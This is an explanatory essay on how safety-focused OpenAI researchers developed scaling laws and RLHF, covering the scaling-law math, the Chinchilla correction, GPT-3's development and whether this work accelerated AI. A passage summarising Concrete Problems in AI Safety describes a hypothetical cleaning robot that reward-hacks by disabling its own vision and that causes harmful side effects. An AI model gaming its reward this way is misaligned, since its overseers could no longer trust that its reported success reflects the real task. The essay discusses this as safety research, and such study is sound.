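# How safety-motivated researchers contributed to frontier AI through scaling laws and RLHF

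## Who the researchers were and what they are accused of

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Between 2017 and 2022, some of its researchers helped develop scaling laws and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the AI industry now relies on. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. They led to GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

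Much of this work came from safety-motivated researchers, meaning people who had taken up AI research mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, described those risks to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. A powerful system with a badly specified goal could do a lot of harm quickly. People could deliberately misuse a well-behaved one. At the extreme, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches human abilities in all areas, could destroy humanity. Amodei did not think this was the likely outcome, and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. Critics now say that he and his colleagues sped up the technology they were worried about.

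### Training, compute and the two kinds of research

A language model is a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They measure the error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of that probability, so giving the right token a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later led the creation of ChatGPT, explained the result of pretraining to Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. The pretrained model can imitate almost anything on the web, but a user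 who types in a question may get more questions back. Further training narrows its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or choose example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

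Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, requires specialised chips and therefore money. Amodei recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations that his group first measured scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, roughly the size of an academic grant, and forecast that the trends would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. GPT-3 used 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, according to *What just happened?*, a critical essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021. Few companies would spend that much without some assurance of getting a better model, so a formula about prediction error could influence investment. The expense also explains why frontier capabilities, meaning what the most capable systems of a given time can do, depend so heavily on who is willing to pay.

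Around 2016, writers on AI risk classified research by its purpose. Soares (2016), in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, defined capabilities research as work to make computer systems solve a wider range of problems more effectively, and safety research as work to make systems at any given level of capability more robust and beneficial. He compared AI development to a Moon landing, in which capabilities engineers get the rocket off the ground, safety engineers stop it from exploding, and alignment theorists work out how to aim it. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had chosen to work on alignment theory and studied it mathematically. He thought it infeasible to separate safety engineering from capabilities engineering.

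*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed machine learning systems. It lists five problems and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It might try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or take habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift). The fifth problem, scalable oversight, has received the most lasting attention. In the example, the robot has to learn which items to keep even though its owner cannot check everything it throws away. The term now covers methods that help people judge AI work too difficult or too long for them to check unaided.

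A firm that sold cleaning robots would also want all five problems solved. Amodei saw this overlap as a merit. He told jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, that the most valuable safety research also had substantial value for solving present-day problems. But the 2016 definitions classify research by the researchers' aims, while the accusation concerns its effects. RLHF can count as safety research by its aims and as capabilities research by its effects, and much of the later dispute comes from people applying different tests to the same paper.

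### The safety team, and why it was at OpenAI

Amodei, a physicist by training who had worked at Baidu and Google, joined OpenAI in July 2016. A year later it had about 55 staff, and he told Wiblin that its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Christiano had argued for some time on his blog that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions and train it on their evaluations. Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017. He was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the place to study this approach, and in 2018 he started a larger team to train them on human feedback. Chris Olah, still at Google in 2017, later led OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Tom Brown worked on the first RLHF paper and then on GPT-3. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish worked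 on scaling laws.

TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced Amodei as Team Lead for Safety Research. By the end of 2020 he was vice-president of research, and OpenAI (2020) credited him with collaborating on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-leading the laboratory's research direction. Calling him OpenAI's former head of safety is therefore misleading, because it describes only his early years there.

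The case for working inside a leading laboratory was partly scientific. Amodei distrusted long chains of reasoning that nobody could test, and wanted to study dangers that existing systems already showed on a small scale. He also said there was a general idea at OpenAI that safety researchers have to be at the forefront of AI, where they would be better able to build safety into the final system. Diplomacy was another reason. The team spent some of its time on how rival laboratories might cooperate, and OpenAI worked closely with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, to share safety research and avoid a race to deploy.

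Open Philanthropy (2017), an outside funder concerned with catastrophic risks, reasoned similarly when it recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that leading laboratories could give safety researchers a place to work, make the subject respectable and shape policy. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on risk. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people who judged the strategy sound were therefore very close to the people carrying it out, though this doesn't show that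 their reasoning was wrong.

Amodei had considered whether his work would speed up AI, and he told Wiblin that it might do so "a little bit" but that the effect was probably minor. If it turned out to be too early for anyone to do useful safety work, he would just have done some other machine learning research, and he was happy with that. But that outcome would be harmless only if faster progress in machine learning were harmless. Some outsiders were already critical in 2017. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that by presenting short-run capabilities work as a path to safe superintelligence, OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups working on the real problem.

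### From preference learning to ChatGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano, Amodei, Brown and three DeepMind researchers, among them Jan Leike, publish a method for training game-playing agents and simulated robots on human preferences |
| 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1; Irving's team starts work on human feedback for language models |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
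| Later in 2019 | Irving's team finishes its first RLHF project on language models; Irving leaves for DeepMind and Christiano takes over |
| January 2020 | Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and others publish the scaling laws paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, and soon afterwards sells access to it |
| December 2020 | OpenAI announces that Amodei and several colleagues are leaving |
| 2021 | The departing group founds Anthropic; Christiano leaves OpenAI to work on theory, and Leike takes over his team; Schulman works on WebGPT, a model that can browse the web |
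| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions after training with RLHF |
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5, the base for ChatGPT, finishes training |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Several people outside the safety team were essential to this sequence, so the team does not deserve all the credit or blame for GPT-3. GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, a co-founder, later set OpenAI's research direction with Amodei. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, built up the staff as chief technology officer. Altman became chief executive and secured the Microsoft investment.

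Some of the strongest believers in scaling left OpenAI at the end of 2020, so the departures were not simply an exodus of safety staff. Amodei told Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that his group held two beliefs more firmly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put in more compute, and that compute alone would not give a model its values, so alignment needed its own work. The team that had done the RLHF research on language models mostly stayed or went elsewhere. Of its seven members at the time of the split, none was working at Anthropic in the summer of 2022.

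Schulman is hard to classify. He co-authored a paper with Amodei and colleagues in 2016, but his main field was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. He told Patel that he turned his team towards language models only after GPT-3. In *What just happened?* the former colleague recalls him giving a safety reason for WebGPT, something like a model being more honest if it could look things up. Several alignment-minded researchers joined the project, and ChatGPT grew directly out of it. Fortune (2024) reported that Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August of that year, and that one reason he gave was that he wanted to concentrate on alignment.

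Schulman's motives matter to the argument because critics and defenders both want to cite him as evidence, and the record fits either of two readings. If he was motivated by safety, then safety researchers are responsible for ChatGPT itself. If he mostly wanted to build useful things, he is an example of a capable outsider who would have made something like ChatGPT even if no one had worried about AI risk.

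### The charge, premise by premise

henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, puts the accusation briefly. RLHF turned raw text predictors into helpful assistants, scaling laws took the risk out of spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and people who feared AI supplied both. The comparison is with Leo Szilard, the physicist who at first kept quiet about the nuclear chain reaction because he saw that it could lead to a bomb. henryaj admits not knowing whether all this would have happened anyway, and that admission leaves a hole in the middle of the argument. Set out in full, the charge has five premises:

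1. Safety-motivated researchers did the work, or a decisive part of it.
2. The work raised frontier capabilities, or investment in AI, by a substantial amount.
3. Others would not have done it as soon.
4. The resulting speed-up was harmful.
5. The gains to safety did not make up for the harm.

Defenders mostly grant the first premise, though they question how far the researchers can be treated as a single group. According to *What just happened?*, Christiano is understood to have opposed scaling up language models to help alignment research, while Irving supported it. On the second premise, defenders readily concede that GPT-3 drew attention and money to large language models, but some deny that RLHF contributed much to ChatGPT's success, pointing instead to its convenient chat format and free access.

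Defenders mainly dispute the third premise and those that follow. The third concerns what would have happened if these researchers had not done the work. Defenders appeal to replaceability, arguing that someone else would probably have done the same work soon, so the researchers barely changed timelines (the time left before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society). They answer the fourth premise by arguing that an earlier start can make later progress less abrupt. Slower development, they say, would have left a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that would let AI advance suddenly once developers used it. They answer the fifth by saying that RLHF was the necessary first step towards scalable oversight, and that researchers learn more about dangerous behaviour from models capable of showing it.

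A defender needs to refute only one premise, but cannot use all of these replies at full strength. If another laboratory would have developed RLHF within months, the safety benefits would have come within months too, and the researchers can claim only a few months' worth of them. Likewise, anyone who says that RLHF would have taken years longer without Christiano's team has to accept that any gains to safety research from it would also have come years later. The premises are therefore matters of degree, and the size of the speed-up in the third affects how much there is to weigh in the fourth and fifth.

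Not every critic relies on the whole chain. *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, explicitly declines to say with confidence that accelerating AI was bad for the world, on the grounds that nobody can reliably weigh effects on that scale. It argues instead that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. This argument could hold even if the speed-up turned out to be harmless, but it still requires that the researchers caused one.

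## How scaling laws made progress predictable

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and eight colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A team at Baidu had reported related regularities in 2017, but the OpenAI researchers went further by turning the regularities they found into rules for planning a training run.

According to the paper's statement of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research and Amodei gave guidance throughout. Brown, Radford, Rewon Child and Scott Gray wrote an efficient implementation of the model. Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess prepared the text, and Tom Henighan ran comparisons with an older type of network. At least five of the ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Amodei) later worked at Anthropic. They include both leaders and their adviser, which supports the first premise of the charge, but a later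 job at Anthropic is only indirect evidence of anyone's motives in 2019. The authors thanked Christiano and Olah, among others, for discussions and comments. Neither the introduction nor the discussion mentions safety.

### What the researchers measured

The team trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. This gave them about 20 million documents, or 23 billion tokens. They set aside 660 million tokens for testing and measured each model's average loss on that text. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training text ranged from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

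They also varied the shape of the models while keeping the number of parameters fixed, and found that shape hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Developers could therefore focus more on scale and less on finding a clever design.

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

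| What limits the model | Fitted law for the loss, L | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Loss falls by 16% |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Loss falls by 20% |
| Compute, C | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Loss falls by 11% |

Each row applies when nothing else limits the model's performance, and the compute row also requires that the developer has chosen the best model size for the available compute. Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The exponents are more informative than the large constants, which depend on how the text is split into tokens. The compute exponent is the smallest because extra compute has to be divided between a bigger model and more training.

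Under the compute law, multiplying compute by some factor multiplies the loss by that factor raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times cuts it by about 29%. With the constant from the table, the predicted loss is 2.66 at one petaflop/s-day, 2.37 at ten and 1.88 at a thousand. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right next token rises from 7% to 9% and then to 15%.

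These are small gains for a lot of computing, and each further 11% takes ten times as much compute as the one before. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a recent technical review, attributes the law's influence to the range over which it held rather than to the size of its exponents. The compute trend covered eight orders of magnitude, so there was reason to think that models trained with little compute could predict the results of models trained with far more.

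### What a developer could now work out

Developers already knew from experience that bigger models tended to be better, but they did not know how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget, doubling the model's size means halving the text it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into size. By their estimate, the best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text.

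This seems to conflict with the table, where extra data reduces the loss faster than extra parameters do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that large models need fewer tokens than small ones to reach the same loss. A developer who builds a larger model can therefore reach a lower loss with the same text.

The same reasoning gave a rule for when to stop training. Kaplan and colleagues described the loss during training as the sum of two terms. The first depends on the model's size and shrinks with an exponent of 0.077. The second depends on the number of training steps and shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, about ten times as large. Doubling the size cuts the first term by only 5%, while doubling the steps cuts the second by 41%. Eventually the second term becomes so small that the compute for further steps would have been better used on a larger model. A given amount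 of compute produces the lowest loss when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so the rule is to stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level at which it would settle.

Researchers usually trained a model until its loss was within perhaps 2% of the level it would reach if training continued indefinitely. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that a developer could reach the same loss with 65% less compute by training a model 2.7 times as large and stopping early. The size didn't have to be exact, since anything from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size would need at most about 20% more compute.

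Third, a developer could predict a model's loss before training it. OpenAI tested this within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the power law had continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a stricter test. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI had put a lot of work into making its training methods behave predictably, because a run of that size is too expensive to adjust by trial and error.

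### How a forecast makes spending easier

A company considering a $100 million training run can first train a series of models that cost between $100 and $100,000 each and check whether their losses lie on a straight line. If they do, the scaling law predicts that the full-size model's loss will be about 29% lower than that of the $100,000 model. If the line bends, the company has lost only a small fraction of its budget. Without the law, it would have to train the large model to find out how good it was. The law removes most of the technical risk, but the company still takes a commercial risk, since nobody knows whether a model with that loss will earn back $100 million.

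Some of the people who found the scaling law later argued that predictable improvement, together with the appearance of useful abilities, "drives rapid development" of large models (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* was written at Anthropic, and its co-authors include all five of the scaling-law researchers who had moved there. Amodei was one of the three people who wrote the text. In ordinary speculative research, an institution spends an open-ended amount for an uncertain result. They wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investments in large models, since an institution can spend a known amount for a fairly predictable return, which is easier to justify to the people who control the money in a large organisation.

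They listed other uses too. A developer can check whether a new technique still helps as models grow. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the developer knows to look for a bug.

A forecast can also give developers a reason not to spend money on a larger model for a particular task. Ganguli and colleagues had language models of different sizes predict how people would rate films. The typical error fell smoothly, from 1.06 on a five-point scale for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. The largest model did slightly better than giving every film its average rating (0.98), but much worse than the best specialised system (0.82). Extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system.

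Ganguli and colleagues cited a burst of models on the scale of GPT-3, beginning about a year after it, as evidence that the incentives were strong. The developers included Google, DeepMind, Baidu, Huawei, the Korean company Naver and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. But these companies had also seen what GPT-3 could do, and some would have wanted the prestige of a model like it. The timing can't show how much of the spending came from the formulas and how much from GPT-3's example. The 2022 paper does provide a plausible mechanism for the second premise of the charge, and Ganguli and colleagues had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. They presented the rapid development as something policymakers had to deal with, and did not discuss how much their own 2020 paper had contributed to it.

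### The correction of 2022

The rule for dividing the budget turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper from DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways. First they trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and noted which gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size within each, and looked for the lowest point. Finally they fitted a formula to all the results:

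L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. All three methods implied that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute.

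| Increase in compute | 2020 rule: parameters | 2020 rule: tokens | 2022 rule: parameters | 2022 rule: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two main reasons for the difference. First, Kaplan's team had used the same learning rate schedule for all its models. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run, and the model does best if they finish lowering it when training ends. A loss recorded partway through the schedule was therefore higher than the same model would have reached with a schedule of the right length, which made shorter training look worse than it was. Second, many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend curves slightly at larger sizes.

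To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and was cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size. By their rule, a model the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, needed around 4 trillion training tokens, but GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion.

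Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a conflict between their own scaling laws. Under their rule, the amount of text grew so slowly with compute that, at roughly a trillion parameters, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. They suggested that this might be the point at which a Transformer had learned everything it could from text. The 2022 result suggests a simpler explanation, that their rule increased the data too slowly. If data grows as the square root of compute, the losses predicted by the two laws fall at nearly the same rate and most of the conflict disappears.

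For two years, developers who followed the 2020 rule built models that were too large for their compute budgets. Several of the biggest, with up to 530 billion parameters, were trained on no more text than GPT-3. Some of the spending the paper encouraged was therefore inefficient, which complicates the claim that the paper sped up AI. But the correction did not change the central finding that loss falls predictably with compute. That predictability reduced the risk for investors more than the exact division of compute between model size and training data did.

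### Loss is not usefulness

Scaling laws predicted a language model's loss on a test set, but customers care about how well it does useful tasks. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that whether a lower loss would mean better results on such tasks still had to be investigated. They compared the problem to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies lie behind it. They also had no solid theory of why the laws held, so it was hard to know when to rely on them.

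For example, Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% for the 13-billion-parameter version and 80% for the full model, with 175 billion. The loss fell smoothly as the models grew, so someone who watched only the loss, or tested only the small models, would not have predicted this jump.

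In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how common such surprises are. They found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse with scale, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. The proportion depends on the choice of tasks and on details of the set-up, which the researchers showed can change the shape of a trend. They still accepted that the loss is informative, because models with the same loss tend to perform about equally well, even if one is larger and the other was trained for longer.

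Investors can tolerate this uncertainty because a company that sells a general-purpose model profits from average improvement across many tasks and doesn't need to know in advance which ones will improve. It is a bigger problem for safety, because a single unexpected ability could matter a great deal. The main point of Ganguli and colleagues' paper was that developers could foresee enough to justify building the next model, but not enough to know what harm it might do.

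### How developers use scaling laws now

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) says that developers still plan pretraining by fitting power laws to results from small models, though results on particular tasks remain hard to predict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes scaling laws as planning tools that developers use before they spend a large budget. It also warns that these laws are regularities within one family of experiments, not universal laws of physics.

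Developers have since changed what they are trying to minimise. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but a popular model also uses a lot of compute after training. Larger models use more compute for each answer, and making several attempts at a problem uses more still. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes this compute in the calculation and finds that the best plan shifts strongly towards smaller models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This is the opposite of the 2020 advice to build very large models and stop training them early.

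Researchers have also extended forecasting to reinforcement learning, which accounts for a growing share of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 Nvidia chip-hours for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the share of mathematics problems a model solved, which can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. They also found that training methods level off at different scores, so the best method in a small test may not be the best in a large one. They thought reinforcement learning was not yet nearly as predictable as pretraining.

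Even in pretraining, forecasting has proved more expensive than the early results suggested. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that experiments, rather than final training runs, now make up most of the cost of developing a model. They trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a scaling law appeared but gave imprecise forecasts, and it became accurate only with 256. The smallest models take less than an hour to train on a single chip, so many academic laboratories can afford a search like this. But small errors still grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models, so the team recommends using small experiments mainly to understand how a design behaves as it grows, and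 not relying on the extrapolated loss alone.

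## Why the safety team scaled language models, and what GPT-3 set off

The scaling laws implied that a much larger language model would work better. Although the safety team feared advanced AI, its members wanted to build such a model for three reasons, according to their own recollections and outside reporting. They needed a more capable model to try RLHF on. They also thought good forecasts would make others take AI safety seriously, and they hoped to get far enough ahead of rivals to make the technology safe before anyone released it.

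### A model smart enough for feedback

In *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic's recorded conversation with its co-founders, one of them calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the models of the time weren't smart enough for it. The transcript does not label the speakers, but a listener who wrote out the passage identified this one as Amodei.

The 2017 method had worked on video games and simulated robots. A person can judge whether a simulated robot has done a backflip by watching a short clip, but questions about what people value mostly have to be put in words, and GPT-1 was too weak to produce answers worth judging. Amodei gave this reason before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences", as Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025).

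Amodei made a similar point about other safety methods to Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. In 2018 his colleagues at OpenAI had proposed debate, in which two models argue and a person judges who is right. The quality of the models limited attempts to use it, since a judge learns little from two incoherent debaters. Amodei thought that devising such a method was a very small part of the work, and that most of the learning came from seeing how it failed in practice.

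Still, "the whole reason" is an overstatement. In the same interview with Patel, Amodei traces his belief in scaling to 2014, when he was working on speech recognition at Baidu and noticed that bigger networks and more data kept improving results. He saw the same pattern in other fields over the next three years and calls himself obsessed with it. GPT-1 then convinced him that language was the place to scale, because a model trained only to predict text needed little further training to do many other tasks. He doesn't mention safety in this part of his account. Irving's team also finished an RLHF project on language models in 2019, before GPT-3 existed, so smaller models were of some use for RLHF.

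The need for a smarter model also set no limit on how far to scale. After seeing GPT-3, Amodei wondered whether adding a lot of reinforcement learning might be a better use of compute than more pretraining, but his group kept scaling. In a March 2022 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, he described large models as infrastructure, like a company's computing cluster or offices, that is neutral until someone decides what to build on it. The comparison works for a laboratory that nobody is watching, but less well if the model itself gives competitors a reason to build their own.

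### Forecasts as a way to be heard

Another co-founder, whom the same listener identified as Olah, adds in the Anthropic conversation that the scaling research took place within the safety team because forecasting AI trends would help people take the team and safety seriously. Amodei replies, "Correct."

The founders struggled for credibility. They remember that researchers found ambitious claims about AI slightly embarrassing, and anyone worried about powerful AI had to claim first that AI could become powerful. One founder describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as almost a political project, and recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, to build support for publishing it. Scaling laws, which appeared as straight lines on a graph, were a better argument than the paper's thought experiment about a cleaning robot.

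But a forecast that persuades officials will also persuade investors and rival laboratories, which have more reason to act on it quickly. The scaling laws paper made this worse because it gave readers outside OpenAI the forecast without the worry that had partly motivated it. The founders do recall officials telling them at the White House in 2023 that the government was now paying attention. That was after ChatGPT, whose huge number of users probably did more to get the government's attention than the forecasts did.

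### Build first, release later

The remaining reason comes mainly from Hao. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao began covering AI in 2018 and was one of the few journalists to get inside OpenAI. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has written that, in their experience, she is not a reliable source on Anthropic. The employee does not identify particular errors, and the complaint concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI in 2019. But Hao's account matters a great deal to the accusation against the safety team, so it is worth separating what others confirm from what only she reports.

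When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that people might misuse the model and held back the full version for about nine months. One of Anthropic's founders remembers using GPT-2 in an English airport to write fake news articles and messaging Amodei that it actually worked. A larger model would presumably be better at this. By Hao's account, Amodei accepted that further scaling could increase the dangers, but argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible and not release the result immediately. Altman agreed. The lead over other developers was meant to give OpenAI time to work on safety.

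These three reasons justify different projects. Research on RLHF needed a competent model, but not necessarily the largest possible, and it needed no publicity. Forecasting needed publicity, but most of the evidence could come from small, cheap models, with perhaps one large run as a test. A lead over rivals required the largest possible model and considerable secrecy. OpenAI built the largest model it could and publicly explained how, which fit poorly with the plan to stay ahead.

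### Bill Gates, Microsoft and ten thousand chips

According to Hao, Radford collected a bigger and more varied set of text for GPT-2 while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The result won over many people at OpenAI who had doubted that language was a promising route to general AI. It also became useful for raising money.

In early 2019 Microsoft was considering investing in OpenAI. Hao writes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, already favoured the deal and that Bill Gates was the one holdout. OpenAI's game-playing and robotics projects had not impressed Gates, who wanted a system that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and help with research. Some OpenAI researchers thought a larger model might at least look like a step towards that. In April a few of them flew to Seattle and showed Gates an enlarged GPT-2.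 Hao says this swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Bass (2019) reported the investment on 22 July in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*.

Other sources confirm that Gates had doubts. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Nadella recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". Gates told Altman on a podcast that he had been very sceptical while watching OpenAI's work develop, according to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024). Neither source mentions the demonstration. Nadella's account also makes Gates seem less important. Nadella remembers needing the board's approval for such a large investment, but says it wasn't hard to convince people that the area mattered.

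Critics argue that if the safety team had not scaled up GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested and OpenAI could not have afforded GPT-3. That is possible, but only if Gates could have blocked the deal, and Nadella's recollection suggests he could not. OpenAI also needed money, a motive that none of the safety arguments covers. Some of its researchers chose what to show in the demonstration partly by considering what Gates, who was sceptical, wanted to see.

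As part of its investment, Microsoft was building OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 V100 chips, then Nvidia's best for training. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to train a single language model on all of them at once. At the time, researchers considered a training run on a few dozen chips large, and a doctoral student at a top American university was lucky to have ten. Many colleagues doubted it would work. Some argued for scaling in smaller steps, which they thought would be more measured, scientific and predictable.

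The leadership sided with Amodei for different reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to pursue the most ambitious option.

The published record supports Hao on who led the project but is less specific about the hardware. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI trained its models on V100 chips in "part of" a cluster that Microsoft provided. The paper does not give the number of chips, so 10,000 may fit the proposal or the whole cluster better than the final run. The account of the argument over smaller steps comes from Hao's reporting.

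In hindsight, the cautious colleagues had a point. The team trained seven smaller models for comparison, the largest with 13 billion parameters, but nothing between that and the full 175 billion. Accuracy on three-digit addition jumped somewhere in that gap, and nobody could say where. The size of the run also made it too expensive to retrain the model when the team found that a bug had left some test questions in the training text. They had to estimate the effect of the error instead, and dropped several tests from the results.

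### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Training it took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. That was about ten times as much compute as Google had used for its largest T5 model, one of the biggest of the previous generation.

GPT-3 was interesting because people could give it a new task through the prompt alone. Developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In few-shot prompting, the user instead writes examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and then adds a new case without an answer. To get a translation, the user might type several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and finish with an English sentence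 alone. The model continues the text, and the most probable continuation is a French sentence. The model's parameters do not change, and the next user can give it a completely different task. The method is called one-shot prompting when the prompt contains one example, and zero-shot prompting when it contains only an instruction.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly with examples in the prompt and 64.3% without any. A version of T5 that Google had trained specifically for such questions scored 60.5%. A system that could search 21 million documents for the answer scored 68.0%, slightly less than GPT-3 with examples.

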